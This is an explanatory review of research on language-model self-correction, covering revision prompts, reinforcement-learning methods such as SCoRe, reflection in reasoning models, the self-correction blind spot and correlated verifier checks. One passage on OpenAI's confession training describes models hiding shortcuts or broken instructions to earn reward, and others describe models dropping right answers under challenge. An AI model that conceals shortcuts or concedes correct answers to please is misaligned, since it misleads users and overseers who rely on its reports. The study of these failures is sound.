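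Each model also guessed where its error was and then tried again with that guess as a hint. With hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15%, and Haiku's from 29% to 13%. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected 8 errors with them and 5 without. A wrong hint may lead the model to repeat faulty reasoning, though the study doesn't report how often the hints were right. Up to three rounds of checking and re-solving helped the weaker models much more, correcting 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and 61% of Haiku's. However, the researcher again used the answer key to select wrong starting answers, so extra rounds gave the models more chances to correct an error, with no correct starting answers to spoil.

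Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct. GPT-3.5 classed 62% of its own errors as miscalculations, while DeepSeek classed 77% of its own as errors of logic or misreadings of the problem. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the models labelled their own errors and the correction rates are uncertain. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models.

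### Repeating the same fault

Many real tasks, unlike school mathematics problems, have rules but countless acceptable results. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made of trick questions. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. A valid new question must have a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and must not be too complex or copy a known test question.

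In each of 64 sessions, the model had to produce four items. Three language models judged each item, and it failed if any of them rejected it. On the first attempt, 59 of the 256 items (23%) were valid. The system then told the model which items had failed, so it had more help than a model revising by its own judgement. The model had to explain the failure and write itself advice in three forms (keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions). It retried the failed items with each form of advice, and once without any.

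After these attempts, the average pass rate was 44%. The 197 failed items had four retries each, or 788 in total. About 28% of the retries succeeded, 61% (484) failed in the same category as before, and 11% failed in a new way. Same-category failures therefore made up 85% of the 567 failed retries.

Much of the 85% repeat rate could also be due to chance, because most failures fell into a few categories. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce 75% repeats. The excess of about 11 percentage points is statistically clear but moderate.

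Retries succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 23% for first attempts. Each retry was a new item, so a second try alone would have raised the pass rate to about 41%, even if the models had learned nothing from their failures. Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with the keywords or the instructions. Only the explanation did better on average, and its advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. Models marketed for their reasoning gained no more than the others.

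In one case, o4-mini considered a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double every day until they cover a lake. Its reasoning included the false claim that the puzzle, though widely shared, was not part of the test. After the item failed, the model submitted the same puzzle again with the same justification. Its text mentioned the rule against copying, but the rule had no effect on its choice.

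The automatic judges' verdicts are uncertain. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the items and agreed with the judges only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Before discussing their differences, the students had agreed with each other to about the same degree. If a judge wrongly rejected an item, the model would be led to change something that was fine, which makes reflection look worse than it is.

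### Wavering under challenge

A model may drop a right answer when someone asks "Are you sure?", which is called wavering. The question contains no evidence about the answer, but in ordinary conversation people tend to ask it when they suspect a mistake, and a model that learned from such conversations may treat it as a sign of one. Training on human ratings may strengthen the habit if raters prefer a polite concession to an argument. An automatic system that asks for a review of every answer sends the same signal whether the answer is right or wrong.

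In an early measurement, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 76% to 38% after the first round of criticism and revision, so it must have abandoned at least half of its right answers. GPT-4 kept its answers far more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was more confident in them or less easily swayed by the prompt.

The 2026 results from Stav and colleagues let us calculate the same share for newer models. They asked each model to review its previous answer, not just to say whether it was sure. The table gives the percentage of initially right answers that became wrong.

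| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 0% | 3% | 27% |

The same model can keep its right answers on one task and abandon most of them on another. Haiku gave up none of its 177 right answers on SAT, where it could confirm each one, but 17 of 22 on HLE, where it mostly could not. Its accuracy on HLE still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it also corrected 22 wrong answers. Haiku had so few right answers on HLE at first that many were probably lucky guesses, and replacing those with new guesses does little harm. Revision did more harm on BBEH, where Haiku started with more right answers.

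The wording of the review prompt matters as well. The BBEH prompt told the model to be a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic" but not to assume the answer was wrong, and it let the model reply that there were no errors. Haiku still dropped more than a third of its right answers. It is hard to find measurements of how the leading models of late 2026 respond to a bare "Are you sure?"

In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku could keep or replace its proposed clue. It replaced the clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini Pro changed 38% of its clues and improved. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the prompt or task needs adjusting. A developer can measure this rate without labelled answers by counting how often the final answer differs from the first.

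## Reflection learned in training

Prompting a model to revise its answers often fails because the model changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Training can teach a model when to change an answer. Some researchers have rewarded models for their revised answers. Others rewarded only the final answer and found that their models began to check their work unprompted. Today's reasoning models do this routinely, but in the models researchers have been able to examine, most checking after a first answer only confirms it.

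### Why imitating corrections was not enough

The obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it on examples of correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered each competition problem from the MATH collection twice. Before the second answer, it was prompted to correct any error in the first, without being told whether there was one.

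The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. One set of examples, called STaR after an earlier method, contained only attempts in which the second answer corrected the first. Another set paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. An extended version of each set added examples in which both answers were right.

The table shows results on 500 test problems. The last two columns give shares of all problems, and the last row shows SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed instead.

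| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for revision | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before this training, revision made 30% of the model's right answers wrong. STaR increased that share, presumably because every example contained a correction, so none showed when to leave an answer alone. The extended version prevented most of the damage, but the model also corrected fewer errors. After training on the extended pairs, revision no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any right ones wrong.

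Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the model makes different mistakes as training changes it. As training on the pairs went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with little or no change.

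### Rewarding the revised answer

Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practises on answers it has just written, but it doesn't avoid the second. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting its mistakes or by getting the first answer right and not changing it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded second answers in the ordinary way, first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow.

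SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to improve on an existing answer. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also gets a bonus for progress:

$$\text{reward for the second answer} = r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

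Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, two right answers earn a total reward of 2, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, and two wrong answers earn 0. Changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1, which discourages needless changes.

With this bonus, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right ones, which could train a model to give wrong first answers and then correct them. There is little sign that this happened, since first-answer accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. Second-answer accuracy was 1.8 points higher with it.

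Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points. However, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points when it revised its answers, so SCoRe's actual gain from the first answer to the second is 4.4 points. A model they trained by reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% on its first try. SCoRe's second answer was only 2.6 points better than that and took about twice as much text.

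The gain was larger on programming. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 52.4% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt and 64.6% after revision. Extra computation also helped more when some of it was used for revision. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all 32 were separate answers and by 10.5 points when 16 were revisions of the other 16. These models are now old, and the training covered only one round of revision.

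### Reflection without a prompt

SCoRe's model still revises only when asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek got a model to re-examine its work within a single answer. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, without worked examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that simple rules set the reward by checking the format and the final answer, for example by comparing the answer with a key or running the code.

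The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the value

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes all the tokens in the right attempts more likely and all the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely. If attempts that include "Wait, let me reconsider" succeed more often than others, the model will write such phrases more often, even though nobody has labelled a mistake or demonstrated a correction.

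As training went on, R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate. The model also began to reconsider its reasoning, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning to produce the finished model, R1. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, including selected outputs from the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied R1's reasoning and found that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark reconsideration.

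A model that writes "wait" is not necessarily checking anything. DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after peer reviewers at *Nature* commented on the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, considers it premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models, Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The reward is another reason for caution because it applies equally to every token in an attempt, so a right solution followed by pages of pointless rechecking gets the same reward as one in which rechecking caught an error.

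### How often reflection changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reasoning models do after they reach an answer. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight open models, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line of the reasoning that contained a candidate answer. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

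Over 90% of the reflections left the answer as it was, whether right or wrong. The share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly below 2%. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The paper's own token counts, averaged over the five sets, give somewhat lower shares of 15% to 41%.)

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. A better measure is how many of its wrong first answers a model corrects by the end. The table gives the accuracy of the first and final answers for four of the models. AIME is a hard American math competition, and Math500 is the easiest of the five problem sets.

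| Model | AIME 2025 | Olympiad Bench | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9%, 70.8% | 72.7%, 80.3% | 92.2%, 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.5%, 77.0% | 67.7%, 73.5% | 90.9%, 93.9% |
| Magistral Small | 70.4%, 72.9% | 68.9%, 77.5% | 94.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 85.8%, 86.2% | 78.4%, 82.6% | 95.2%, 98.4% |

Between the first answer and the last, these models' error rates fell by a third to two thirds on Math500, but by at most a tenth on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues note that the models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, and consider this a poor match to difficulty. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per problem on Math500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. Judging by the drops in error rate, however, reflection also corrected the largest share of errors on the easy problems.

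Some of that success may come from how the study identifies candidate answers. In a human check of 426 marked candidates, 6% were faulty. If the marking model mistakes an intermediate result for a first answer, the study counts a correction of an error that the tested model never made. A few such cases would noticeably affect the result on Math500, where fewer than one in ten first answers is wrong.

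The study also excludes corrections made before the first candidate answer. A model that notices a wrong sign halfway through a derivation and goes back to fix it has reflected in the usual sense, but the study counts this as part of the first attempt. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,558 after it, so most of its opportunities to catch a mistake came before the point where the study starts counting reflection. The findings apply to rechecking a finished answer and do not show how much reflection helps a model reach one.

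Cutting reflection short saves computation but lowers accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model, which predicts from the question alone whether reflection will help, and allowed up to three candidates on questions where it predicted a benefit. This saved 24.5% of the tokens, with an accuracy of 81.8%. That is 2.9 points lower than without early stopping, or about a fifth more wrong answers.

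### What models learn from examples of reflection

If rechecking rarely changes an answer, it is unclear why training on text full of it makes models better. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues made six training sets from solutions in which the right answer appears more than six times. They cut the solutions at the first candidate answer for the first set, at the second for the second set, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection had only about half as many problems as the one with the least.

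Kang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions written by Qwen3-8B. The models that learned from six candidate answers were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those that learned from one. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points, and corrections after the first answer contributed 0.3. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was similar, at 3.8 points, but corrections contributed 1.15. They suggest that repeated checks expose the model to several ways of solving each problem, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

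They also varied the share of example solutions that contained an actual correction, from none to all. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one did not rise with this share. It stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues, who had found a year earlier, using separate first and second answers, that imitating corrections does not teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

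Reinforcement learning on final answers also improved accuracy mainly by making first answers better. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. The smaller model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from later reflection, and the larger gained 4.6 and 0.3. The gains were more evenly split in SCoRe, which explicitly rewards correction. Its final accuracy was 11.8 points above that of the original model's first answers, with 7.4 points coming from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

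### Errors in the model's own text

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge, or because it doesn't check what it has written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by presenting the same error in two places. For the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", the text "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the cause.

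The benchmark has three sets of items: trivial questions like this one, school word problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a faulty step, and competition problems with real errors from older model-written solutions. Tsui tested 14 open models that were not trained as reasoning models. The table gives the average share of items on which they still reached the right answer.

| Items | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | The same, with "Wait" added |
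|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Competition problems (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

and sets it to zero if the model never corrects the user's version. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. This does not mean that models miss 64.5% of their mistakes. It means that they succeed about a third as often when the error is in their own reply as when it is in the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer on 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error was the user's and 42.7% when it was in its own reply, so its blind spot on them was 57%.

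Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. In Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off, "Wait" raised average accuracy from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The reasoning models in the study had a small or even negative blind spot, and some often began with "Wait" on their own.

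Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how many right answers a model would abandon if "Wait" were added to every answer. They therefore don't establish that adding it every time is safe.

Tsui also inserted the errors himself, including those in the models' replies, and many are mistakes that the tested model would seldom make. For comparison, he took errors that small Llama and Qwen models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so they could correct at least that share of their errors. The rest may reflect missing knowledge. Real mistakes are thus much harder for models to correct than inserted ones, even when they appear in the user's message.

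### Explanations of the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on" in the example answers used for fine-tuning. In collections of ordinary chat answers, the typical example contains none, because people write and prefer polished answers. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

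To test the idea, he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts that include corrections, nearly all of them about subjects other than mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though two of the three test sets are mathematical. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 61.9% when the error was in the model's reply. But it fell from 79.7% to 67.8% when the error was in the user's message, which also shrinks the blind spot because the measure is based on the ratio of the two accuracies. If the second accuracy had stayed at 79.7%, the remaining blind spot on these questions would have been 22% instead of 9%.

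This result is compatible with the finding that examples of correction don't teach models to correct themselves, because the experiments looked at different kinds of error. Tsui's training made a model more likely to question an inserted error that it could recognise. Kumar and Kang studied models' own errors, which are harder to recognise.

Tsui also measured the average difference between two small models' hidden states when the error was in the reply and when it was in the user's message. He then subtracted this difference while the model processed its own reply. On word problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4% at the strongest setting, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model's internal record of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error.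 "Wait" hardly shifted the hidden states in this direction, so it must work in some other way, which Tsui does not identify.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a mathematical explanation in July 2026. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the hidden states and multiply the matrices that carry it from one token to the next. The spectral radius $\rho$ of the product, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether the disturbance grows or fades. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho$ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it if its relative effect on the hidden states, $\kappa$, satisfies

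$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The support for this is weak. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so it rules out practically nothing in the cases where the blind spot is supposed to exist. The explanation for the effect of "Wait" uses a $\rho$ of 0.95, at which there is no blind spot according to the paper's theorem. The proof of the threshold also derives that $\kappa$ must be smaller than this value, then concludes that it must be larger.

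The theory doesn't fit Tsui's experiment either. It assumes that only the user's error, not the model's own, enters the network as fixed text, but Tsui inserted both as fixed text. Petrova and Vejsiu's figures are also inconsistent. They give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four language models, but their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. They also pair the 64.5% with a "correction accuracy" of 35.5%, as if the blind spot were the share of errors left uncorrected. Under Tsui's definition, the two would be equal only if the models always corrected the user's version. The training-data account has better support, because Tsui changed the data and measured the effect.

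### Reasoning and factual errors

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a model can recompute a doubtful step, but it can't recompute a fact such as a person's birthday. When Tsui presented real errors in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer on 5% of its 76 factual errors and Llama-3.1-8B on 11% of its 130. Both are small models without reasoning training, but their results illustrate the limit of further thought. It can bring out a fact that the model learned but failed to use, or reveal a contradiction between two statements, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

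The HalluHard results suggest the same for a much stronger model. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by 5 percentage points, and adding web search then lowered it by about three times as much. The comparison covers only one model, and it can't show whether reasoning helped by catching errors or by producing better first drafts.

To separate those two effects, researchers would need the full reasoning text so they could do a count like the one by Kang and colleagues. Outsiders can do this for open models such as DeepSeek's, but not for Claude or GPT, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

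### Training a model to report its failings

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a check that comes after the model delivers its answer, whereas reflection happens before. OpenAI trains the model to produce a second output, a confession, in which it reports whether it broke an instruction or took an unintended shortcut. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce confessions. In December 2025, OpenAI described the method as an early proof of concept.

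Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list without using the built-in sorting function, and the model uses the function anyway. The program sorts correctly, so it would pass a test of its output, but in a truthful confession the model would report that it broke the instruction.

The confession is a separate output so that it can be rewarded separately from the answer. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* explains that reinforcement learning rewards a mix of qualities, including correctness, style and safety, which can lead to dishonest answers. An answer that discloses a shortcut may score lower than one that hides it. If graders score the confession only for honesty, hiding the shortcut there doesn't increase the model's reward.

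A confession is still the model's judgement of its own work, so it should be most useful for failings that the model can recognise. In the sorting example, the instruction and the program are in the context, so the model only has to compare them. But if a model has learned a wrong date, it can honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

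## Checks by other models, and several checks in a row

A model that has learned a wrong date will probably accept it when checking its own answer, but a different model may have learned the right one. Developers can therefore have another model check an answer, run several checks in a row, or let a group of models vote or debate. The benefit depends on how often the checkers make the same mistakes as the generator and as each other.

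### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, used it to compare pairs of open models. They tested 37 models from seven families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, science and social science. The verifier received the problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

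Models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in another family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own work, and they accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written. Training the Qwen models for reasoning made them better at solving problems and at checking other families' solutions, but it also made them accept more of their own errors.

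Lu and colleagues measured how similar in content each pair of models' solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Among pairs from different model families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

Differences between the solvers may explain part of this pattern. When a strong model checks solutions from other model families, many of them come from weaker models, which have more room for improvement and tend to make errors that are easier to spot. A strong model could therefore gain less from checking itself even if it had no bias towards its own work.

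Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains may also be small because some models already check their work while solving the problem, which leaves less for a second pass by the same model to find. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the search counted phrases, not actual checks.

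Gains also varied by task and were larger on sudoku, logical satisfiability and mathematics than on questions about science, social science or common sense. Checking a finished sudoku takes far less work than solving one, but checking who signed a treaty requires the same knowledge as answering the question. Although matrix multiplication is pure calculation, it also gained little because the verifier has no obvious shortcut and has to redo the multiplication.

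### Accepting one's own errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated a verifier's bias towards its own errors from the differences between solvers. They tested six small open models that can read images on five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where a lesion is. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation.

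The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. Their balanced accuracy was about 55.5%, where guessing gives 50%, so they must have accepted roughly 82% of their right answers. The factor $t/f$ is therefore only about 1.15. At the study's average accuracy of 41%, such a check would raise accuracy to about 45% among the accepted answers.

To test for bias, Jin and colleagues had every model judge every wrong answer from all six models, without being told which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical model accounted for some verifiers accepting more answers in general and some generators making more convincing errors. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept between 78%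 and 93% of its own.

A model might simply prefer its own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that found this preference in models that grade text, including *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). To check for it, they ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, a verifier accepted its own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and its own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones. More than half of the bias towards errors could therefore be a general preference for its own answers. The 7.1-point difference between the two gaps is statistically significant for the six models together, but not for any single model after correction for multiple tests.

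A verifier may show this preference even without recognising a familiar style, because it may work out its own answer and accept the proposed one if they match. This favours its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Another of the study's experiments supports this explanation. When the models answered questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Using this second attempt as the check raised the false-accept rate to 83–95%, depending on the dataset. Hiding the draft gains little if the model then has to solve the same problem again. Chain-of-Verification also hides the draft, but it asks smaller questions that the model is more likely to get right.

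Jin and colleagues got better results by changing what the model had to check. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first answers again without seeing the accepted answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a lesion is on when one answer places it on the left and the other on the right. A fresh call is given only the image and this question, and records what is visible. A last call decides which answer the observation supports.

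MirageCheck lowered the average false-accept rate to 39.5%, against 58.9% for the best alternative method. Its balanced accuracy of 61.2% implies that it accepted about 62% of the right answers. The factor $t/f$ is then about 1.6, which would raise the accuracy of accepted answers from 41% to about 52%. When the verdicts were instead used as feedback for five rounds of revision, accuracy hardly changed with MirageCheck and fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary check.

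### What repeated checks gain

A developer with a mediocre verifier might run it several times and deliver only the answers that pass every check. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, every right answer passes, and each check lets through 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the wrong answers would pass five checks, and 99.8% of the delivered answers would be right.

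But some wrong answers are harder to catch than others. Suppose half are obvious and have a 10% chance of passing a check, while the other half are convincing and have a 50% chance. The average is still 30%. Of 100 wrong answers, on average 5 obvious ones and 25 convincing ones pass the first check, and 13 of these 30 pass the second, a rate of 43% instead of 30%. The rate rises because each check removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, leaving harder ones for the next.

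Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a particular wrong answer passes one check. After $k$ checks, the share of delivered answers that are right is

$$r_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,m_k}, \qquad m_k=\text{average of }\alpha^k\text{ over all wrong answers}$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer depends on how much $\alpha$ varies:

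$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of }\alpha}{\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average of $\alpha$. The correlation is 0 if all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and 1 if each one either always passes or never does.

Han describes the spread of $\alpha$ with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Then

$$m_k=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{a+j}{a+b+j}$$

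For an average of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is about 1.63. Each factor in the product is the share of remaining errors that pass the next check. For the first five checks, these shares are 30%, 51%, 62%, 69% and 74%. The table tracks 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

| Checks | Wrong answers left if checks are independent | Share right | Wrong answers left at a correlation of 0.3 | Share right |
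|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 76.9% | 150 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 91.7% | 77 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 97.4% | 48 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 25 | 95.3% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 99.999% | 9 | 98.2% |

The two cases are identical after one check, so a developer who tests only one check and extrapolates will miss the problem. After five checks, the share of wrong answers is 20 times as high as it would be if the checks were independent.

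In this example, more checks keep helping, though more and more slowly. If the verifier can never catch some errors, there is a ceiling. With $s$ for the share of errors that always pass, reliability cannot exceed

$$r_{\max}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,s}$$

Suppose 20% of the errors always pass. Then 100 of the 500 wrong answers remain with the 500 right ones, however many times the check is repeated, and reliability cannot exceed 83%. A verifier that misses different errors could help more than repeating the same check. If it caught 70 of those 100 errors and accepted all the right answers, reliability would rise to 94%.

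A developer can estimate the correlation between a verifier's verdicts by running it twice on each of a set of known wrong answers. Suppose it accepts 30% of them on each run and 15.3% on both. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept only 9% on both, so the correlation is $(0.153-0.09)/0.21$, or 0.3. The wrong answers must come from the generator that the system will use, since planted errors or another model's errors may be easier to catch.

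The ceiling on reliability is much harder to estimate. In one simulation, Han compared a verifier that always accepts 10% of the errors with one that accepts the same 10% of errors 97% of the time. Reliability can reach at most 91% with the first but approaches 100% with the second, yet the two were hard to tell apart from five verdicts per answer.

Han's note is a preprint from July 2026, and its tests use only synthetic data. They show that the method can recover a correlation Han built into the data, but not that real verifiers behave this way. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Han also misreads Tsui's blind spot as the share of errors that survive self-checking, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that figure. The mathematics does assume that the checks are interchangeable, like repeated runs of one model, so it only roughly describes a chain of different verifiers.

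### When another check lowers reliability

Real verifiers also reject right answers, and each additional check removes more of them. In Han's second example, the errors are the same as in the first, but the verifier accepts only 67% of right answers on average, and some are more likely to pass than others. Reliability rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty.

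This happens because the remaining errors become more and more convincing. After four checks, a fifth would accept 75.0% of the remaining right answers and 74.2% of the remaining errors, so it still helps slightly. A sixth would accept 76.5% of the right answers and 77.7% of the errors that remain after the fifth, so it would remove a larger share of the right answers than of the errors.

Even at its best, this system delivers few answers. Out of 500 right and 500 wrong answers, only about 91 right and 25 wrong ones pass all five checks, compared with 333 right and 150 wrong ones that pass a single check.

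After many checks, reliability depends on the answers that almost always pass. If these make up a smaller share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, further checks eventually lower reliability. A verifier that rejects right answers because of unusual wording could have this effect, since few right answers would be safe from rejection. An average true-accept rate above the average false-accept rate guarantees that the first check helps, but not that later ones do.

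Han claims that if a system draws a new answer after each rejection, false rejections only slow the system down and do not lower precision. Resampling doesn't raise precision either, so in this example about 21% of the answers that pass five checks would still be wrong.

### Panels of judges

If every verifier must accept an answer, one false rejection is enough to discard a correct answer. A majority vote still gives the right result as long as fewer than half of the verifiers are wrong. If nine verifiers were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

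*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent such judges are. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tasks were natural language inference, in which the judge decides, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

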